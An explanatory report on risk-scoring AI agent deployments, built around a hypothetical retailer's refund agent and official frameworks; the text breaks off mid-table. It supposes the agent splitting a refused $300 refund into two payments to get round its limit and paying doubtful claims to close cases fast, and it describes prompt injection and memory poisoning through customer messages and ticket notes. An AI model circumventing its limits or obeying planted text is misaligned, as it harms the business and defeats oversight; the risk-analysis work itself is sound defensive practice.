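# Scoring the risks of AI agent deployments: inherent risk, residual risk, key risk indicators and tolerance thresholds

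## What risk scores are for, and what changes when software acts on its own

Risk scoring means estimating how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. Organisations use the estimate to decide whether to go ahead with an activity, how much to spend on protecting it and when to stop. Companies have long scored fraud, fire and failed suppliers this way, and some now have to score AI agents too. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, towards a goal someone has given it. Because an agent can make a payment or change a customer's record, an error in its reasoning can cause a loss before anyone sees the error.

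A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer reports a missing parcel, the agent looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due, and if so pays it. The agent will usually be right, but the retailer still has to know roughly how much the agent's mistakes could cost, how far its safeguards reduce that cost, and who is accountable for whatever cost remains.

### The vocabulary of risk

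A risk has a likelihood, the chance that a harmful event happens, and an impact, the severity of the harm if it does. Many organisations score each from 1 to 5. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that its numbers give an order but not equal distances. A 4 need not be twice a 2, so multiplying the scores can mislead. Counts and sums of money don't have this problem. Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day, the average refund is £40, and with nothing to stop it the agent would wrongly pay 2% of requests. It would then make 40 wrong payments and lose £1,600 on an average day.

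A control is any measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less costly, such as a permission limit, an automatic check or a human approval. Inherent risk is the risk of a deployment before counting a stated set of controls, here £1,600 a day. Residual risk is the risk that remains once those controls are counted at their tested effectiveness. If the retailer adds an automatic check against its order records, and tests show that it stops three in four wrong payments, ten a day still get through and the residual risk is £400 a day. The set of controls needs to be stated because almost every deployment already has some. For example, an agent with no access to the payroll system is already under a permission limit, and two assessors who disagree about whether to count that limit will reach different inherent scores.

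Risk appetite is a broad statement of how much risk an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims. The retailer might accept some wrong refunds to keep service quick. A tolerance threshold turns that appetite into a measurable limit that requires a set response when crossed. For example, if wrong refunds exceed £500 in a day, the agent might have to stop paying refunds and pass its cases to staff.

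The retailer may not discover wrong refunds until weeks later, so it also needs earlier signs. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a regularly measured quantity that shows whether a risk is rising or falling, such as the share of refunds going to customers who have already claimed twice that month. A key control indicator (KCI) shows whether a control is working, such as the share of payments that passed through the automatic check. The risk register lists the identified risks with their scores, controls, owners and indicators. Each risk has a risk owner, the named person who answers for it and has the authority to reduce it or stop the activity.

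Most of this language is older than AI agents. ISO 31000, a guideline published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2009 and revised in 2018, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as harm. It sets out a cycle of establishing the context, identifying the risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and then monitoring and reviewing. The paired terms inherent and residual risk come more from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a group of American accounting and finance associations. Under its 2004 framework for enterprise risk management, revised in 2017, managers assess a risk first as if they had not responded to it (inherent risk) and then with their response in place (residual risk).

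The use of indicators draws heavily on banking practice. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Banks manage it with loss records, departments' assessments of their own controls, and KRIs with thresholds. Losses from a refund agent that overpays would fit this definition. "Tolerance" has the least settled meaning of these terms. In 2004 COSO used it to mean acceptable variation around an objective, while ISO's companion vocabulary, Guide 73, uses it to mean readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment. The narrower sense given above, a limit with a set response, suits a system that runs all day.

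### Action-space and autonomy

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives one of the fuller official accounts of agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which reached version 1.5 on 20 May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, so it works from features that agents usually share, such as some ability to plan, decide and act independently over multiple steps.

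An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes instructions in ordinary language, may draw on a memory of earlier exchanges, and produces a plan. Tools connect the model to other systems and let it search a database, send an email or move money. Protocols standardise how it communicates with those tools and with other agents. The organisation adds controls and keeps logs. In the refund agent, the model reads the complaint, calls a tool to fetch the order, and uses the result to choose the next step. It continues this way until it calls the payment tool or closes the case, so nobody has to write the whole sequence in advance.

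IMDA separates two properties of such a system. The first is action-space, the set of things an agent can do, which is determined by its tools and its permissions on them. An agent may work only inside a sandbox, an environment where it cannot affect anything outside, or it may reach the organisation's internal systems or outside services. In each system, it may be able only to read, or also to write. An agent that can use a computer with a browser has a very large action-space, since it can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing.

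Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without a person's approval. It depends partly on the instructions, which can prescribe a detailed procedure or leave the agent to its own judgment, and partly on how closely people are involved. IMDA describes four levels of involvement:

- a person reviews and approves every action
- agent and person work together, with approval at significant steps such as any payment
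- the agent asks only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount
- the agent runs without approval and people may audit its actions afterwards

Autonomy and action-space can vary independently. IMDA describes one software engineering agent that searches and reads any file on its own but cannot alter any, and another that can browse the web and modify files but may need a person's approval at each step. The first has more autonomy, and the second has more action-space. A retailer could let its agent judge every case freely but only draft the refund, or let it pay any amount once a clerk has agreed. As a rough rule, action-space limits how bad the worst event can be, and autonomy affects how often something unplanned happens. IMDA sorts the two this way in its list of risk factors.

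### What the standard method assumes

ISO 31000 includes guidance to expect change, and no standard requires a system to stay the same. But in the usual routine, a team agrees a score in a workshop, enters it in the risk register and reviews it the next quarter. This works well when the system is stable, its procedures are known, its events happen slowly enough for periodic review, and one person owns it. An agent weakens each of these conditions, though not always to the same degree.

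A risk score describes the system as it was when tested. For the statistical models that banks use, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) generally places validation, the check that a model performs as expected, before first use, with monitoring afterwards. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model controls when that model changes. The refund agent, however, may run on a rented model that the supplier can update without the retailer changing anything. Even between updates, the same complaint can lead to different actions on different runs, so testing can estimate the agent's error rate but cannot establish that it always does the right thing. Bought-in models have long posed this kind of difficulty. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methodology, and it recommends continued monitoring of their products. The difficulty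 arises more often with agents, and the first sign of a change may be something the agent does.

A conventional assessment also lists what could fail at each step of a documented process, so it depends on the work following those steps. IMDA points out that an agent can misread the user's intent and plan accordingly, drift from an earlier plan, or call the right tool with the wrong input. If the refund agent can also issue store credit, but the retailer put its automatic check only on card payments, the agent may settle a complaint with store credit and meet no control, even if it isn't trying to evade one. How much this matters depends on the system's design. According to IMDA, agent systems in most companies mix fixed rules with some autonomy. Step-by-step assessment still works wherever the rules fix the path.

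Periodic review is based on the idea that little can go wrong between reviews. Suppose an update raises the refund agent's error rate from 2% to 10% the day after a quarterly review, and the automatic check still stops three wrong payments in four. On these illustrative figures, the daily loss rises from £400 to £2,000. Over the 90 days to the next review, the retailer loses £180,000 instead of the expected £36,000. The loss passes the £500 threshold on the first day, but the retailer will notice then only if it measures losses daily.

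The obvious fix, having a person approve every payment, has limits. One clerk approving 2,000 refunds in an eight-hour shift would have about 14 seconds for each. IMDA warns that this kind of continuous oversight causes alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes.

Ownership becomes harder to assign once agents pass work to one another. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, contrasts the older practice, in which each model had a named owner and an independent validator, with networks of agents in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. IMDA gives an example close to the retailer's. A support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain size. The customer is promised a refund but doesn't receive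 it, and the heads of customer service and finance can each say that their own agent did its job. An outside supplier adds another party that might be responsible. The Federal Reserve already asks banks to assess dependence between models, but a bank can usually map the links between its statistical models in advance, whereas some agents choose which other agent to call while they are running.

### The gap in US bank guidance

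The clearest official sign that agents fit the standard method badly is that US bank regulators left them out of their new guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their previous guidance, the core of which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. A footnote calls generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the scope. It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the document does not cover.

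The definitions would have fitted agents poorly even without the footnote. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and model risk can arise from decisions based on its output. A person can review such an estimate before acting on it, but a refund agent's output is the payment itself. "Inherent risk" also has a narrower meaning in SR 26-2 than in enterprise risk management. It reflects a model's assumptions, complexity, inputs and data constraints, and SR 26-2 treats the importance of the model's use separately.

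The practical effect of the exclusion is debatable. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies state that failure to follow it will not alone result in supervisory criticism. The American Banker contributor agrees that the agencies were right to remove rules that did not fit, but objects to the lack of replacements. The contributor expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test and monitor their agents.

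A replacement was at least in prospect. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, "in the near future". News coverage had not reported one by 5 December 2026, but only the Federal Register, where US agencies publish such notices, could confirm whether it had been issued. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, wrote in September that the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The umbrella group for state supervisors had also just published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

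The OCC then filled part of the gap on its own. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name, following an executive order, for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) describes its contents as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The summary also reports that the scope and frequency of model-risk work may be adapted to a system's rate of change, its non-determinism and its reliance on models that a third party continuously updates.

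The OCC nevertheless keeps agents inside ordinary risk management. It says that examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category and that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. An agent's failures belong with operational, compliance or credit risk, and controls could tighten as the possible consequences grow. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to those consequences. The OCC observes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This does not bind retailers, but it suggests that the regulators see the problem as lying in the specific procedures for models, and still expect the general method of identifying, measuring, monitoring and controlling risk to work.

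### The order of work

For an agent, that general method becomes the following sequence, which keeps roughly to the ISO 31000 cycle:

1. Describe the agent, its action-space and its autonomy, and identify what could go wrong.
2. Score each risk before the stated controls.
3. Replace points with frequencies and losses where points would mislead.
4. Test the controls and score the residual risk.
5. Set tolerance thresholds and the response to crossing each one.
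6. Name the risk owners, who decide whether to accept, reduce or refuse what remains.
7. Choose KRIs and KCIs, with a threshold for each.
8. Rescore when the model, its tools or its permissions change, after an incident, and when a connected agent fails.

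## Describing the agent and identifying its risks

A risk score holds only for the agent as tested, so an organisation has to describe the agent in writing before scoring it. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), changes to an agent's model, tools, credentials or environment can shift its risk profile. A good record lets someone check months later whether the running agent is still the one the team assessed.

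### What to record

The retailer's refund agent reads orders and a carrier's tracking data, writes notes on support tickets, emails customers and pays refunds. It handles 20,000 cases a month, and only exceptions go to a person. About half the cases end in a refund, averaging $80, so the agent pays out roughly $800,000 a month. The payment tool rejects any refund above $200. These figures are illustrative and replace the simpler ones used so far.

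| What to record | Refund agent (illustrative) | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide refund claims and pay those that are due | Shows which actions fall outside the job |
| Model and version | A supplier's language model, with its exact version and start date | Test results hold only for the version tested |
| Instructions | The refund policy, and the rule for what counts as an exception | A change of wording can change decisions |
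| Tools that only read | Order records; the carrier's tracking data | Bad data can mislead the agent, but the agent cannot alter the data |
| Tools that write | Ticket notes; emails to customers; refunds up to $200 | These actions have effects outside the agent |
| Data reached | Names, addresses, purchases | Sets what the agent could leak |
| Memory | Ticket notes, which stay on the customer's file for the next case | An error or a planted text can come back later |
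| Systems and agents it depends on | The carrier's tracking service; any agent that sends it cases or acts on its notes | Faults can arrive from outside |
| Human approval | Exceptions only | Shows which actions nobody sees beforehand |

The record should also identify what enforces each limit. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the system over limits stated only in the agent's instructions. The payment tool's $200 limit will block a $250 refund whatever the agent decides. An instruction not to pay more than $200 gives much less assurance, because the model may misread it or a customer's message may lead the model to ignore it.

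The rule for exceptions needs the same care. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA and the NSA in the United States and with agencies in Canada, New Zealand and Britain. If the refund agent decides which cases are unusual, a misreading that leads it to pay a bad claim may also stop it from sending that claim to staff.

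These records belong in an agent inventory, a central list of every agent the organisation runs. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a user, a department or a supervising agent, and issuing all identities from one system. Otherwise agents multiply without central management, a problem IMDA calls agent sprawl. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend periodically comparing the list with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent that isn't on it. The comparison can find agents that nobody declared, which an inventory built from forms would miss.

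Permissions go out of date too. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The inventory should therefore take permissions from the live systems, since the design document shows only the intended permissions.

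A finished description sometimes shows that the task doesn't need an agent. IMDA observes that fixed workflows serve some uses better. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays out $800,000 a month and reads customers' addresses is hard to reconcile with that advice. The retailer could use fixed rules to pay simple cases, such as a parcel the carrier reports lost, and keep the agent for complaints that need interpretation. That would expose fewer payments to the model's mistakes.

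### Choosing what to score

A team can score the refund agent as a whole, each class of action it takes, or the workflow that runs from the complaint to the payment. A single score for the whole agent is easy to maintain and compare across the inventory, but it gives looking up an order and paying out $200 the same score. Averaging the two makes payments look safer than they are, while using the score of the riskiest action may lead the team to impose heavy controls on harmless look-ups.

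Scoring classes of action avoids this. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-automation company based in Singapore, took this approach when it replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the answers to put each type into one of three tiers.

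| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and carries it out once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
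| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Changes to live software, security settings or permissions | Nothing |

The percentages are shares of tickets, not of risk, and the 10% that stay with people may hold most of the possible harm. IMDA's account gives no error rates, so it shows a workable way of sorting actions but not how safe the result is. One weakness of the sorting is that none of its three questions is about likelihood. In the first tier, the person who confirms the action is the one who asked for it, which is little protection if that person is an impostor. Reversing an action also may not undo its harm. If the agent grants access by mistake, Dayos can withdraw it, but the user will still know what was in any file they have already read. The agent also judges each incoming ticket's urgency and complexity, so a ticket it misreads could get the wrong treatment.

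For the refund agent, the same questions separate ticket notes, which staff can correct, from emails and refunds. Nobody can recall an email, and getting money back from a customer is slow and often not worth the cost. A small team can't realistically review 10,000 payments a month. The Dayos tiers don't quite cover refunds, which are individually minor, hard to reverse and too frequent to approve one by one.

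Classifying actions also misses risks that arise when an agent combines them. Reading an order is harmless, and so is sending most emails, but an agent that does both can send one customer's address to another. Only an assessment of the workflow would catch this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a support agent that retrieves account information and relies on an outside scheduling component, which an attacker compromises. The agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and poor separation between agents lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. A score for the support agent alone would have reflected little of the loss.

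*A Safety and Security Framework* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety and security emerge partly from the interactions among models, tools, data and the software that coordinates them. The agencies likewise consider it insufficient to analyze each component separately. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that models a system as a set of controllers and the actions they command. For each command, analysts consider what happens if it comes when it shouldn't, fails to come, comes at the wrong time or lasts too long. For the refund payment, the possible failures include paying a refund that isn't due, not paying one that is, and paying before the carrier has finished looking for the parcel.

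Workflow analysis takes longer, involves several departments and still misses any route that nobody thought to include. For most deployments, the best approach combines one inventory record for each agent, scores for its classes of action, and one walk through each workflow to look for combinations that create risk. A full map of the dependencies between agents is most useful when something changes or fails.

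### Finding what could go wrong

A search for risks can begin with the features of the deployment. IMDA divides these into factors that affect impact and factors that affect likelihood. Impact grows with:

- how little error the business use can tolerate, and how many important processes rely on the agent
- access to sensitive data, especially if the agent remembers it between sessions
- access to external systems, which the agent could leak data to or overload
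- the range of its actions, and whether it can write as well as read
- how hard its actions are to reverse.

Likelihood grows with autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, exposure to outside data, and reliance on an agent that another company provides or operates. Access to external systems is listed under both impact and likelihood because an agent can send something harmful out or take something harmful in. The refund agent ranks fairly high on impact, since it moves money and sees personal data. Its task is not very complex, which lowers the likelihood, but it reads messages from anyone who has placed an order, which raises it. A team can use these factors to decide where to look for risks, but they aren't events it can count.

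A framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, goes further by linking an agent's capabilities to named risks, and those risks to controls. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) defines a capability as something the system can do on its own, such as run code, search the internet or carry out a business transaction. The framework is based on capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same job, while one tool can do several. A team lists its system's capabilities, looks up the risks attached to each, and adds the baseline risks that come with any agent's components and design. It then keeps the risks that exceed a minimum score for impact and likelihood, and adopts or adapts the controls listed for them. In the paper's two invented examples, the team keeps 10 of 38 applicable risks for a research assistant and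 25 of 48 for a coding agent. More risks remain for the coding agent partly because its company uses a lower cut-off.

The refund agent has at least three of the framework's capabilities. It carries out business transactions, sends official communications and manages data. In a system of several agents, GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* treats any one agent's capability as a capability of the whole system. This rule guards against clearing each agent separately and overlooking what they can do together.

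In GovTech's worked example, a ready-made list yields 35 possible risks for a fact-checking system of six agents, and the team keeps six. Four of these concern prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in material a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text could get in through a weak model, a poorly designed tool, a web page or a stored file, and the method lists each route separately. Separate entries help a team place controls, but a risk register could then count one attack four times. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support, which excludes speculation but also leaves out failures that nobody has published yet.

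A list of risks organised around security and malfunction can also omit harm to people the agent treats badly. In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for agents that builds on the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The risks it covers include discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, problems in how people interact with agents, and loss of control (PPC Land, *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, 2026). The refund agent might believe well-written complaints more readily and refuse customers whose English is poor. The retailer would lose no money on those refusals, so a search for losses would miss them.

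In the Berkeley profile, misinformation includes an error by one agent that other agents reuse. If the refund agent wrongly notes that a customer admitted receiving a parcel, a second agent may reject that customer's next claim because of it. Loss of control covers agents that evade oversight, resist shutdown or spread copies of themselves. The refund agent has few tools, which leaves little room for the extreme cases, but it is quite possible that the agent would pay a $300 refund as two refunds of $150 after the payment tool refuses the full amount. The Berkeley profile also warns that an agent's risk profile is more than the sum of its functions, so an agent is not cleared just because each function passes separately.

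The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort security risks into five categories. Each points to something different in the refund agent:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs. If its credentials also allow it to edit orders, anyone who takes over the agent can edit orders.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks the agent's permissions when it starts and never again.
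- **Behaviour:** the agent reaches its goal in a way that nobody wanted. Told to close cases quickly, it may pay doubtful claims because payment ends the complaint.
- **Structural:** the trouble comes from connections. A fault in the carrier's data that shows every parcel as undelivered could make thousands of claims look valid at once.
- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct why a payment happened, because the records are scattered or the agent's reasoning is opaque.

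The categories overlap. The procurement scenario, the agencies' example of a privilege risk, also depends on a compromised tool and on misplaced trust between agents. Accountability differs from the other four because poor records make a wrong payment harder to notice, explain and correct, but don't cause one by themselves. In a risk register, it usually makes more sense to note for each risk whether the logs would reveal it than to list "accountability" as a separate risk.

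None of these lists is complete, and a team that works through all of them will find the same risk several times under different names. The team can use one list as its base and check the others for gaps. GovTech's list is the most convenient base because it starts from what the agent can do and ends with controls. The Berkeley profile fills most of its gaps on harm to people.

### Following untrusted data

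Threat modelling shows how an attack such as prompt injection would work against a particular agent, which general lists of risks can't do. A team takes the attacker's position and works out who would gain from misusing the system, what they can reach, and what sequence of steps would get them what they want. This produces specific attack scenarios that the team can score. IMDA names memory poisoning (planting false information that an agent stores and later relies on), tool misuse and privilege compromise as common threats. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a reference threat model for agents that teams can use as a starting point.

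For agents, the most useful part of this work is often taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through the workflow to see what it can influence. The language models at the core of most agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection wherever untrusted data can get in, as NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* explains. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as text, and nothing reliably stops it from obeying the wrong one. CSA Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), which the country's cyber security agency published in June after a public consultation, also recommends mapping workflows to find the points that attackers could exploit. For the refund agent, the tracing goes like this:

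1. Mark every input that an outsider can write. The customer's message is the obvious one. The carrier's data comes from another company. Even the retailer's own order records contain text that customers typed, such as delivery instructions.
2. Follow each input to the model. Once the model has read untrusted text, treat everything it produces in that case as untrusted too.
3. Follow the model's output to the tools that write, which here are ticket notes, emails and refunds.
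4. On each route, look for a check that works outside the model and that the text cannot influence.

The route from the customer's message to the payment has one such check, the $200 limit, which caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. The route from the message to the ticket note has no check. Notes stay on file for the next case, so an instruction planted in one could take effect weeks later, when the message that carried it is no longer in view. A reviewer who looked only at the later conversation would see nothing wrong.

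The refund agent has three inputs and three tools that write, so it has nine routes, few enough for a small team to check by hand. An agent that browses the open web has far more. Khoo and colleagues object that threat modelling is highly complex for developers without security training, which is partly why they offer their checklist. The retailer could use the checklist for every agent and trace routes only for those that both read outsiders' text and can take damaging actions. Tracing also won't find mistakes that arise without untrusted text, such as a misapplied refund policy.

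### Writing a risk that someone can score

"Hallucination" is too vague an entry for the risk register. It refers to language models' tendency to produce plausible but false statements, but doesn't specify what the refund agent would do as a result. Without that detail, the team can't estimate how often the problem happens or what it costs, or choose a control. A payment based on a false tracking status calls for a check against the carrier's records, while a false promise in an email calls for a check on outgoing messages.

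A usable risk statement gives a cause, an event and a consequence. The event should be something a person could count in last month's records, as in "The agent misreads the carrier's data and refunds a customer whose parcel arrived, so the retailer loses the money." Khoo and colleagues similarly say that each risk should come from an element of the system, involve a type of failure and result in a hazard. Their types of failure are a fault in the agent itself, manipulation from outside, and a malfunctioning tool or resource. One of their entries covers the overwriting or deletion of database tables or files, whether the cause is a fault in the agent or outside manipulation. For the refund agent, it is better to write a separate risk statement for each of these causes, even though the event looks the same in the payment records.

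| | Wrongful refunds by error | Mass fraudulent refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent misreads a message, an order or the carrier's data, or misapplies the refund policy | Fraudsters plant instructions in customer messages, and the model follows them |
| Event | The agent pays a refund that is not due | The agent pays refunds that are not due on many accounts within a short time |
| Consequence | The retailer loses up to $200 each time and seldom gets it back | The retailer loses up to $200 on each payment until someone stops the agent |
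| Limits already in place | $200 per refund; exceptions go to a person | The same, but neither limits the number of refunds |

As full sentences for the register, the two entries read:

- **Wrongful refunds by error:** Because the agent misreads the evidence or misapplies the policy, it pays a refund that is not due, and the retailer loses up to $200.
- **Mass fraudulent refunds:** Because the agent can mistake text in a customer's message for an instruction, fraudsters get it to approve false claims on many accounts, and the retailer loses up to $200 on each until someone stops the agent.

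Errors of the first kind will probably occur every month, mostly one at a time, and a sample of past cases would show roughly how many. The fraud may not happen for a year, but a message that works once can work again on other accounts. If it produced 1,000 refunds at the limit, they would cost $200,000, a quarter of what the agent normally pays out in a month, and the monthly average of past errors is almost no help in estimating the risk of such a loss.

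Other failures need their own entries. When the agent refuses a refund that is due, the customer bears the loss, and the retailer may learn of it only from a complaint. The fault in the carrier's data would produce a burst of wrong payments much like the fraud, but searching for planted instructions would not catch it.

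## Scoring inherent risk

An inherent-risk score depends on which controls the team leaves out. Before scoring, the team should write down its baseline, the limits it treats as part of the agent.

### Choosing the baseline

When scoring inherent risk, a team could ignore every control, count only the limits built into the deployment, or count every control now in place. The choice makes a large difference to the refund agent's worst case, for example if fraudsters make 1,000 false claims and the agent treats them all as valid.

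| Baseline | What the team counts | Loss (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | Nothing | No ceiling; $1 million if each claim is for $1,000 |
| Design limits only | The agent's tools, its permissions and the $200 payment limit | At most $200,000 |
| Current controls | The design limits, plus staff review of exceptions | At most $100,000, if staff stop half the claims |

The baseline without controls describes an agent that the retailer doesn't have and couldn't safely test. It also has no natural stopping point. Assessors who ignore the payment limit could also ignore whatever keeps the agent out of payroll. Almost any agent that can write to a system would then get the top score, so the scores wouldn't help the retailer decide which agents to examine first.

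Counting all the current controls turns an inherent risk score into a residual one and gives credit for the controls before anyone has tested them. The risk register could no longer show how much the retailer depends on staff to review exceptions. If the staff stopped doing this, the "inherent" risk would jump even though the agent hadn't changed.

Counting only the design limits works better. The team can read those limits from the live systems and run the agent in a sandbox with the same limits in force. The limits change only when someone changes the deployment, which is a reason to rescore anyway. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, takes much the same approach, defining inherent risk as the potential for harm under the system's intended authority and exposure, before crediting any deployment control. A strong control lowers the residual risk but does not change the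 inherent class. The refund agent's intended authority is to pay up to $200 at a time, so that limit belongs in its baseline.

A workable rule is to include a limit in the inherent risk score only if it fixes what the agent can do, whatever the model produces. This includes the payment tool's $200 limit but not an instruction to pay no more than $200. The score excludes staff review of exceptions because it depends on people catching bad claims. It also excludes an automatic check against the carrier's records, even though the check runs outside the model, because it filters individual payments and will miss some bad ones. The team has to measure how well the check works before counting it as reducing risk.

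The $200 limit belongs in the baseline only while it is hard to change. If any administrator can raise it to $500 without review, the worst case above is closer to $500,000. The register should record who can change each limit in the baseline.

*R-BED* also separates three routes to harm: a system can fail, someone can misuse it, or it can cause harm while working as intended. A baseline should cover all three. As an example of the last, the refund agent might correctly apply a generous policy to customers who have learned to exploit it, and accuracy tests would not reveal the loss.

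### A weighted formula that counts approval twice

Once the baseline is fixed, the team needs a way to turn the description of the agent into a score. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for financial institutions that keep an inventory of their agents. Their Degree of Autonomy score has three inputs:

- Impact, I, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could do. An agent that only looks up information scores 1. One that makes recommendations to a person with real authority scores 5. One that writes directly to a trading or credit system, with no human confirmation, scores 10.
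- Autonomy, A, runs from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, a person can intervene before a timeout, and at 3 someone reviews the logs daily. At 4, only exceptions reach a person, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions.
- Tool access, T, is a sum with a cap of 20. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads an external source, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones.

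The business owner sets the impact value, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. The formula is then:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. An agent that scores 28.5 or more (75% of the maximum) is in Tier 1, the highest tier. Tier 2 starts at 15.2 (40%), and any agent below that is in Tier 3.

The refund agent has two tools with irreversible effects, emails and refunds, which add 10. Ticket notes add 2.5, the carrier's tracking data 1 and the order records 0.5, so T is 14. Only exceptions reach a person, so A is 4. Suppose the business owner sets I at 6, because mistakes cost money directly but the payment limit keeps each one small. Then:

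R = 0.6 × (6 × 4) + 0.4 × 14 = 14.4 + 5.6 = 20.0

This puts the refund agent in the middle tier. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of I, since any value from 4 to 9 gives the same tier.

Without a cap on the points from tools, an agent with many harmless tools could outrank one that moves money. Narayanan and Nagaraj test this with an invented indexing agent that has 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Simple addition gives it 32 points and ranks it above three of the invented agents in the middle tier, while the capped formula gives it 9.2 and the lowest tier. The cap is still crude, because an agent reaches it with either forty tools that read internal data or four that make irreversible changes.

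Narayanan and Nagaraj also state that tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier. This is true of an agent that gets nearly all its points from tools, because the tool term adds at most 8 points and the middle tier starts at 15.2, but not of an agent already close to a cutoff. The refund agent gets 14.4 points from impact and autonomy, and four tools that only read internal data would add the 0.8 it needs to reach the middle tier.

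A more serious flaw is that A measures human approval, which is a control. If the retailer has a clerk approve everything the refund agent does, A falls from 4 to 1, the score falls from 20.0 to 9.2, and the agent drops to the lowest tier. If the team then lists the clerk as a control and reduces the residual risk accordingly, it counts the clerk twice. The clerk may be counted a third time in the impact score, because the scale's description of a 10 specifies that no person confirms the action.

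The formula also keeps every agent under full approval in the lowest tier. With I at 10, A at 1 and the maximum for tools, the score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which is below 15.2. An agent that can place trades is therefore in Tier 3 if a trader approves each one. Tier 1 agents must pass tests for prompt injection and supply at least 500 sample runs before use, while Tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. If the trader approves trades out of habit, the bank is relying on the lightest testing for a dangerous agent.

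A team can fix the score by setting A to 5 for every agent when it calculates inherent risk, and counting approval only in the residual score. The refund agent then scores 23.6, which is still in the middle tier. But the formula becomes 3 × I + 0.4 × T, so autonomy no longer distinguishes between agents, and the team needs to reset the cutoffs because an impact of 5 alone now gives 15 points. Autonomy also depends on how much the instructions leave to the agent's judgment. A team could score that part without counting any control, but *Recursive Governance* has no scale for it.

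Other designs avoid the problem by keeping the quantities apart. For example, *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) has separate terms for likelihood, impact, active controls and the remaining exposure, and it treats human review as a control.

### Letting the highest score decide

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 makes the agent high risk. The refund agent's scores below are illustrative.

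| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
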